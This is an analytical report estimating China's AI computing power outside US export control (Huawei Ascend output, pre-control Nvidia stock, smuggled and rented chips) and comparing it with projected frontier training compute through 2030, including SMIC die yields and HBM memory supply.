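# Can China's AI computing power outside US control keep pace with frontier training compute through 2030?

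## What is being compared, and in what units

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators, which work in parallel for weeks or months. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. China makes its own chips, chiefly at Huawei, and has obtained foreign ones by several routes. Judging whether its domestic and foreign chips together can keep pace with the largest training runs through 2030 is partly a matter of counting, and published counts often disagree because they count different things.

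In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted chips by arithmetic performance and network bandwidth. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower networking, for Chinese buyers. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia then sold China the much slower H20 until April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and withdrew it in May without enforcing it. A rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

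### Why chips beyond reach matter

Chips are one of the few means governments have to influence how AI develops. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes export controls as the hardware-level enforcement most fully in operation today. Some proposals would instead build controls into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could support reporting to governments, and warns that such changes would take a long time to reach commercial production.

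The US Congress was still negotiating a modest version, the Chip Security Act, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations, or a signal that reveals a chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version that applies the requirement to covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would not cover a Huawei chip in Shenzhen or, in practice, an Nvidia chip that has been in a Chinese data centre since 2023 and stays there.

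People disagree about how much that matters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a scheme in which states ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather their chips into monitored data centres and track new production. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier. But Barnett worries about the absolute quantity of untracked chips, because even if governments can track a large share of all chips, the rest may be enough for one large unmonitored run.

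In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) is less concerned about old hardware, arguing that rules on newly made chips would be enough because the uncontrolled fraction of the installed base shrinks as new chips are added. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals similarly tolerated a transition of several years. As Gomes states, the argument depends on all new AI chips carrying the mechanism. A country with its own chip industry can decline to fit it, and even a shrinking fraction may still be a large number of chips.

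Time helps Gomes's case in one respect, because a fixed stock of old chips will soon be too small to match the largest training runs if those keep growing several-fold a year. But Barnett's threshold would not rise with the frontier, and would probably have to fall, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability (Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year). The same stock of chips could therefore be too small to compete at the frontier but still large enough to break a ban.

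### The ungoverned pool and its parts

The ungoverned pool is the AI computing power a state can use without licensing, monitoring or on-chip control by the governments that restrict chip exports. China's pool has four sources, and a fifth is borderline.

- Domestic chips: Huawei's Ascend line is the largest, with Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others behind it. Some of these chips contain foreign parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip that found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Controls on parts can limit how many chips Huawei finishes, but they give foreign governments no hold over a finished one.
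- Stock from before the controls: these are the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s that Chinese firms bought while the sales were legal. Company filings make this the easiest part to count.
- Smuggled chips: these reached China in breach of the controls, and the estimates are correspondingly wide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025.
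- Rented capacity, or remote access: the chips stay in another country, such as Malaysia, and a Chinese company uses them over the network.
- Licensed chips: the US government has approved their export to China.

Rented capacity was legal and largely unlicensed until November 2026. Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for a data centre elsewhere, but generally not to ship them to another company's data centre that then rented them to a Chinese customer. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Congressman Michael Lawler told colleagues that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence when chips are destined for data centres that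 supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and gives existing services 90 days to obtain one. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. Either way, rented capacity depends on American decisions in a way that Huawei chips in China do not.

Licensed chips are harder to classify. The US government can decide how many are exported and who receives them. Once they arrive, American officials may have no way to see what runs on them, unless the licence or a later law provides for inspections or location checks. An unmonitored licensed chip adds to Chinese computing power in the same way as an H800 from 2023. It still makes sense to count licensed chips separately, because a change of policy can raise or cut their number from one year to the next.

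These definitions change the total considerably. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that all the computing power China can use is equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. More than a third of that is rented abroad, so a count of chips on Chinese soil would exclude it.

### Three comparisons

Whether China is catching up or falling behind depends on what its computing power is compared with. Analysts use at least three comparisons, and China can be catching up on one while falling behind on another.

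One comparison is between China's stock, all the computing power installed at a given date, and the largest single training run under way anywhere. It helps show whether a Chinese developer could train a model at that scale at all. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses this test and argues that national totals matter less than how much computing power one laboratory can concentrate. It projected 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, yet judged that China had enough to match the leading American runs, which then used about 100,000 chips. It also expected a patchwork supply to fail once a single run needs millions of chips. Counting the whole stock favors China, since no single run could use all of it.

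Comparing China's total stock of chips with America's covers more than the capacity for the largest training run, because chips are also used to serve users, run experiments and train less prominent models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related point that export controls are less effective against an individual training run than against a whole ecosystem. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips might match the rival's biggest model but have far less computing power left for everything else.

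The remaining comparison is between flows, the computing power each side adds in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, a gap of roughly 25 times. This is a gap between companies rather than countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei has domestic competitors. In the same analysis, Epoch AI also estimates a gap of nearly 200 times for 2026, counting only the Huawei chips that could be supplied with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. This estimate leaves out Huawei chips with foreign or slower memory.

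The comparisons can give increasingly different results over time. Suppose that each year side A doubles its stock, side B triples its own, and the largest single run grows fourfold.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's stock | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| B's stock | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Largest single run | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| B's stock ÷ A's stock | 10 | 15 | 22.5 |
| A's stock ÷ largest run | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
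| B's additions ÷ A's additions in the year | – | 20 | 30 |

A's computing power has quadrupled, but it has fallen from a tenth of B's to less than a twentieth. A could still just manage the largest training run if it gave up nearly all its other computing work. If one project can use at most half of A's computing power, A loses the ability to do the largest run during the second year.

The ratio of yearly additions gives early warning of a widening gap. Leaving aside chips that wear out, the ratio between two stocks rises whenever the ratio between their yearly additions is higher. In the table, the ratio is 20 for additions and 10 for stocks, so the gap will widen. A Council on Foreign Relations forecast shows the same pattern for Huawei and Nvidia. On assumptions the Council calls very aggressive, Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027, while its aggregate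 computing power falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year. If a stock gains the same amount every year, its growth factor falls. A stock of 10 that gains 10 every year doubles in the first year, then grows by half, then by a third. To keep pace indefinitely with a frontier that grows fourfold a year, the additions themselves must eventually grow fourfold a year. A single purchase that doubles the stock equals half a year of such growth.

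### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be very useful. The 4.6 million Chinese accelerators in the CSIS projection include 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and an H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Most recent estimates therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a quantity of chips as the number of H100s with the same total rated arithmetic speed.

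Epoch AI computes the figure by dividing a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's speed in that format, 1,979 trillion operations a second (TFLOP/s). For a chip without native 8-bit support, it divides the 16-bit speed by 989 TFLOP/s. Both H100 speeds are for "dense" calculations. Data sheets often quote a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros.

Mixing these formats can badly distort a comparison. CSIS rates an H100 at 4 petaflops, which matches the sparse 8-bit figure, and so finds that the major American laboratories had about 30 times the 300 exaflops China was aiming for in a national computing network. If the Chinese target refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic, the like-for-like ratio is a little over 7. BIS avoids part of the problem by using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.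 An H100's score is nearly the same for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule equals about 760 H100s.

H100e measures only theoretical arithmetic performance, and its most obvious omission is memory bandwidth. When a model generates text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 counts for only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving models to users. The nearly 200-fold gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's domestically supported output in 2026 also shrinks to 71-fold when measured by total memory bandwidth, Epoch AI estimates. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) treats arithmetic performance as most directly relevant to training and as a strong proxy for performance at running models, though the H20 is an exception.

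Even with a consistent method, a chip's H100e value depends on the number format used in training. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e based on its 16-bit speed. Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the H100's speed but not the 910C's, because the 910C has no native 8-bit mode. Its value then falls to about 0.38 H100e.

H100e also leaves out networking and software. An H800 counts as one full H100e despite its slower links to other chips, and in a large run slow links leave processors idle while they wait for data. Software can determine whether a run finishes. Epoch AI recounts that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the run failed even with help from Huawei engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. H100e therefore probably overstates how useful Chinese chips are for training.

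### From operations to chips

Training runs come in FLOP and stocks come in chips, so any comparison between them needs a conversion:

N = F / (p × u × T)

N is the number of chips, F is the training compute, p is the rated speed of one chip, u is the utilisation (the fraction of that speed a real run achieves), and T is the length of the run in seconds.

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would need about 146,000 H100s running for 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation. Each chip performs 989×10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.96×10^14, useful operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.42×10^21 operations per chip. The number of chips needed is 5×10^26 divided by that figure.

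The number of chips needed changes in proportion to each assumption. With the other assumptions unchanged, a 200-day run would need 73,000 chips, and a fall in utilisation to 30 percent would raise the requirement to 195,000. A run using four times as much compute would need about 585,000, unless the developer trained for longer or got more computation out of each chip.

Utilisation also reflects weaknesses that H100e leaves out. The original run would take about 190,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, at 0.77 H100e each and the same 40 percent utilisation. If poorer software and networking held utilisation to 25 percent, it would take about 305,000.

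## How fast frontier training compute is growing

The run of 5×10^26 FLOP in the last example is about the size of the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Grok 4's training run is the largest in Epoch AI's published estimates. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from there, it will be about 2,000 times bigger by the end of 2030, compared with about 400 times bigger at threefold growth. China's prospects depend heavily on which rate is closer to the truth, and on whether anyone has already trained a model with much more compute than Grok 4.

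### The origin of the fourfold figure

In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train notable AI models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates and found nearly the same rate, 4.1-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch counts a model as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it has historical importance, or it runs a product with many users.

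The 2024 analysis gives separate figures for frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute on release, because many notable models were small for their time. Frontier training compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, but only 4.2-fold a year after a slowdown around 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers before 2018 could scale up quickly because their experiments were small relative to the hardware available, but that training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. The 4.2-fold figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3-fold.

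Training compute for language models grew much faster, about 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, because they started far below the frontier. After they caught up around 2020, growth among the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year (with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3). Compute for the top models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grew about fivefold a year, and for Meta's about sevenfold. Epoch AI recommended summarizing these trends as "4-5x/year".

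It also checked the summary against individual models. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from there gives 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra also falls within the predicted range. This is a fairly weak test, since both models were in the data behind the growth rate. Someone with only pre-GPT-3 data would have chosen a rate anywhere from three- to sevenfold a year.

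Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of four- to sixfold. This is higher than the earlier fourfold figure mostly because it covers only those models. For notable models of all kinds, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

### How the trend is fitted

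The fivefold trend is based on language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute at release. Analysts plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly growth factor. One such fit, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, used 42 models released from 2020 onwards and found growth of 4.8-fold a year, with an interval of 4.1 to 5.6. The line fits well, with release date accounting for 91 percent of the variation.

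But companies rarely publish their training compute, so many of the points on the graph are estimates. If a developer discloses a model's parameter count and the number of tokens (word fragments) it was trained on, outsiders can multiply the two and then multiply by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15×10^23 FLOP. For a closed model, outsiders can instead start from the number of chips and apply the earlier formula for chip requirements in reverse. With either method, an error in any input causes a proportional error in the estimate.

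The confidence interval accounts for the scatter of models around the trend line, but not for an error that most recent estimates share. If the estimates for 2020 are right but those for 2026 are four times too high, growth measured between those two years would be about fourfold a year rather than the apparent fivefold. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models after early 2025 are limited.

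The interval also widens quickly in a projection. Over four years, training compute would grow 256-fold at a rate of 4x per year and almost 1,300-fold at 6x per year.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Training compute rises when developers use more chips, buy faster ones, keep them busier or run them for longer, and the growth factors for these multiply. Epoch AI finds, from 38 large language models, that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 1.4 leaves about 3.6-fold annual growth in the computing power in use at any one time.

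Training compute has probably grown since 2018 mainly because training clusters use more chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. A separate study of leading AI supercomputers found that their performance grew 2.5-fold a year and their number of chips 1.6-fold, according to the newsletter Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. This implies that performance per chip also grew about 1.6-fold a year.

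If supercomputers grow 2.5-fold a year and training runs lengthen 1.4-fold, training compute should grow only 3.5-fold, not fivefold. Part of the gap comes from some developers training across several clusters, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Some of it may be noise, since each estimate uses a different set of models. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, but on a logarithmic scale 1.4-fold is only about a fifth of fivefold. These estimates are good enough to rank the drivers of growth, but not to forecast each one precisely.

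Longer training runs are also the source of growth most likely to stop contributing. If a developer must finish a model by a certain date, starting a month earlier gives another month of computing but commits the developer to older chips and training methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of T years delivers effective computing proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

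On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the limit. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the optimal run would last under six months. A developer who expected slower progress could reasonably train for longer. Epoch AI also calculated when runs would reach a limit of a full year, which is about March 2029.

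Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute should slow unless developers add chips faster than before. The same analysis estimates that compute would have grown 3.2-fold a year (interval 2.3 to 4.3) if every run had lasted equally long. Fourfold annual growth through 2030 would therefore require developers to add hardware faster than they have recently, even though it would be a modest slowdown from fivefold.

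### Growth in the world's chip supply

The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has since slowed further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total computing power of AI chips installed worldwide roughly tripled in 2025, but its growth will settle at 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

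Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of AI computing power only if runs last longer or use a larger share of that stock. A run's share is the developer's share of the stock multiplied by the fraction of its chips that the developer assigns to the run. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year and runs lengthening 1.4-fold, training compute grows 3.5-fold a year if the run's share stays the same. For fivefold growth, that share must also rise by about 40 percent a year. After runs stop lengthening, it must double every year for fivefold growth, or rise by 60 percent a year for fourfold growth.

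So far the leading laboratories have taken a growing share. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, roughly fourfold growth a year. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 put Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory at 1.0 million and xAI at 0.6 million. Together the five had about 6 million H100e.

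That was probably less than half of the world's working total. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI used much of the rest. These figures are quite uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between frontier research and other businesses.

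Anthropic and OpenAI have since kept buying large amounts of compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips, since chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026.

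This growth cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI describes two laboratories that start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80 percent in about three years, which would be late 2028 if counted from the end of 2025.

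From then on, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's. A laboratory would still have some room to put a larger fraction of its chips into one run. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments also took most of the research compute in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the total. But taking chips from users reduces revenue, and taking them from experiments slows the research that improves the next model.

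The alternative is for the whole industry to build faster. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects compute growth to slow but not stop, because even constant spending adds chips each year and the chips keep improving.

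### What is known about the largest runs of 2026

The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 4.3-fold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. Since then, the largest publicly known run has grown less than that trend would suggest. In mid-2026, a summary of findings on Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4 as the largest. If nobody had trained a larger model by the end of 2026, average growth since GPT-3 would fall to about 3.1-fold a year.

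Nobody outside the laboratories can rule out a larger run, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal data on the company's own runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

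Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, and that some of the models needed well under 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure covers all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites McCandlish's clarification that it includes reinforcement learning, the stage after a model has learned from text.

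Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. He guesses about 3×10^26 FLOP for the first version of Fable 5. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but concedes that Anthropic cannot see their data. If so, OpenAI, Google or xAI may have used considerably more compute for models of similar ability.

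Nesov's comment also shows how uncertain outside estimates can be. Nesov had earlier estimated, partly from the prices and likely profit margins of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, that training took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power. After the disclosure, Nesov changed the assumed number format, utilisation and amount of training text per parameter, and halved the estimate to 25,000, which was also compatible with the prices.

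The disclosure does not directly refute the fivefold trend, because the trend follows the models with the most compute, and a Claude model below 10^26 FLOP may not be among the top five. It does weaken the case for inferring a model's training compute from its abilities. Analysts who assumed that the best models of 2026 continued the trend would have overestimated the training compute of most Claude models, and they may have made the same mistake with other models.

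Laboratories may also have stronger models in-house than those they have released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026, the last clearly stronger than anything Anthropic had released. Their training compute is unknown. Nesov suspects that even the strongest is more efficient rather than much bigger, and expects the next large increase in training compute, to perhaps 1.5×10^27 FLOP, from a run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also lists a November report that Anthropic had delayed its next training run over safety concerns.

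### A high and a low starting point

The evidence supports two estimates of frontier training compute at the end of 2026. The high estimate extends the trend from Grok 4, which gives about 4×10^27 FLOP at fourfold annual growth and over 5×10^27 at fivefold. The low estimate assumes that the largest run has stayed near 5×10^26 FLOP. The fourfold estimate is eight times the low one, a difference equal to a year and a half of growth at that rate.

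Enough hardware exists for a run at the high estimate of 4×10^27 FLOP. Such a run needs about 1.2 million H100e for 100 days, or 430,000 for nine months, on the earlier assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million. But nobody has announced such a run, and what is known about Anthropic fits the low estimate better. The high estimate is more useful as an allowance for undisclosed runs than as a best guess.

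The table projects fourfold growth from each starting point to the end of 2030 and compares the result with the world's chips in two cases. In the first, chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. In the second, spending stays at its 2026 level, and sales grow only because a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's data. Both cases start from 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and another 33 million in 2026.

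| | Low start | High start |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run at the end of 2026 (FLOP) | 5×10^26 | 4×10^27 |
| Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) | 1.3×10^29 | 1.0×10^30 |
| H100e needed for a nine-month run in 2030 | 14 million | 111 million |
| Share of the world's chips if sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 0.6% | 5% |
| Share of the world's chips if spending stays flat | 3% | 25% |

The shares are somewhat too low because they count every chip sold by the end of 2030, including those that arrive after the run begins. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock nine months earlier would be only half as large. Still, the low start looks manageable in both cases, while the high start is manageable only if the chip boom continues. With flat spending, a single run from the high start would need a quarter of the world's AI chips. A laboratory that owned 40 percent of the world's chips and put a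 quarter of its own into one run would be using 10 percent of the total.

Continuing the boom would be very expensive. For sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year, close to the recent 70 percent annual growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies. At that rate, spending would grow from nearly $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, to about $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but that is better evidence about the next round of data centres than about an eightfold rise in spending.

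If an hour on an H100 costs $2 in 2026 and computing keeps getting cheaper at the recent rate, the 2030 training run would cost about $36 billion from the low starting point and $290 billion from the high one. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year on all its compute.

If efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, the low run needs just under 4 gigawatts of electricity in 2030 and the high run nearly 30. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 works out at about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt, a ratio that has risen by about a third a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for all its data centres in 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's summary, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. If the largest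 site's capacity roughly doubled each year after that, the low run could fit into a single site, but the high run would have to be spread across many.

Fourfold annual growth until 2030 is therefore plausible from the low start, although hardware per run would have to grow faster than its recent 3.2-fold a year. From the high start of 4×10^27 FLOP, growth probably has to slow before 2030. If training compute grew from there only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 1.6×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, close to the 1.3×10^29 FLOP that fourfold growth gives from the low start.

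## How much computing power China's own chips add

If training compute grows fourfold a year from the low starting point, the largest run of 2030 will need about 14 million H100e for nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100e in all of 2026. How fast that output can grow depends on the factories that make processor dies and memory, and on the plants that package them into finished chips. The scarcest part limits the number of chips. In 2026 that part is memory, but by 2030 it could be processor dies.

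### Processor dies

A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a chip's processor dies do its arithmetic. Huawei designs its own dies and relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the densest modern chips, so it uses older machines that have to expose the same layer several times. This slows production and raises costs.

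SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, belongs to the 7 nm class (the number labels a generation of technology, and smaller is better). It fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase that density by only about 20 percent. It also expects SMIC to stay in the 5–7 nm range until at least the end of the decade, because Chinese-made replacements for the chipmaking machines SMIC lacks are unlikely to arrive before then.

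Many of SMIC's dies are also defective. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7 nm dies work, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC. This fraction, the yield, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random with density D, a die of area A works with probability e^(−DA). In an Epoch AI example, a process that yields 70 percent on a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12 percent on an 800 mm² die.

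The same defect density would give a yield of about 18 percent for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and about 35 percent for the roughly 400 mm² dies in its successor, the 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about three times as many good dies from each wafer. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations forecast, McGuire offers a more pessimistic explanation. The 950 has a lower rated performance than the 910C, which could mean that SMIC is struggling to make advanced chips at all, and that TSMC made most or all of the earlier Ascend dies.

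Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 don't show how many AI chips China can make itself, because the dies in those chips could all have come from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the two years of shipments needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, fewer than Huawei obtained from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC did make some of the dies, and expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026.

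SMIC's capacity is better evidence. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's 950 chip contains about 800 mm² of processor silicon, and a wafer has about 70,700 mm². If half of each wafer's area ends up in working dies, a million chips a year take only about 1,900 wafers a month, or 3 percent of SMIC's 2026 capacity. If only a third does, they take just under 5 percent. The supply of dies would therefore limit Huawei in 2026 only if SMIC's yields were extremely low.

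SMIC makes phone processors on the same lines as AI chips, and the phone processors are smaller and more profitable. But its capacity can keep growing because the controls on chipmaking equipment have gaps. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American restrictions six months late or never, which gives Chinese factories time to stockpile machines. Some older lithography machines that can make 7 nm chips remain legal to sell. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that Dutch and Japanese sales were still the core gap in June 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories.

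### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total purchases at 13 million.

Most of these stacks went into the Ascend chips of 2025, and Epoch AI has estimated how many were left at the start of 2026. Thirteen million stacks of 16 GB come to 208 million GB, and Epoch assigns 80 percent of that, or 166 million GB, to Huawei. By then Huawei had built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If one package in five failed, those chips used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate.

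Smuggling adds an uncertain amount. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, of selling restricted HBM to China. Patel and colleagues reported that the distributors attached the memory to chips that did not work, and thought that exposing the trade in 2025 had stopped it. To estimate the amount smuggled, Epoch AI treats the distributors' unusually high revenue as smuggling income and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB. It estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, and that memory smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI calls these figures highly speculative, and they would be wrong if the revenue had risen for another reason.

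Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's leading memory maker, and the much smaller XMC. CXMT makes ordinary memory in very large quantities but has only begun to convert production lines to HBM. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, then 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

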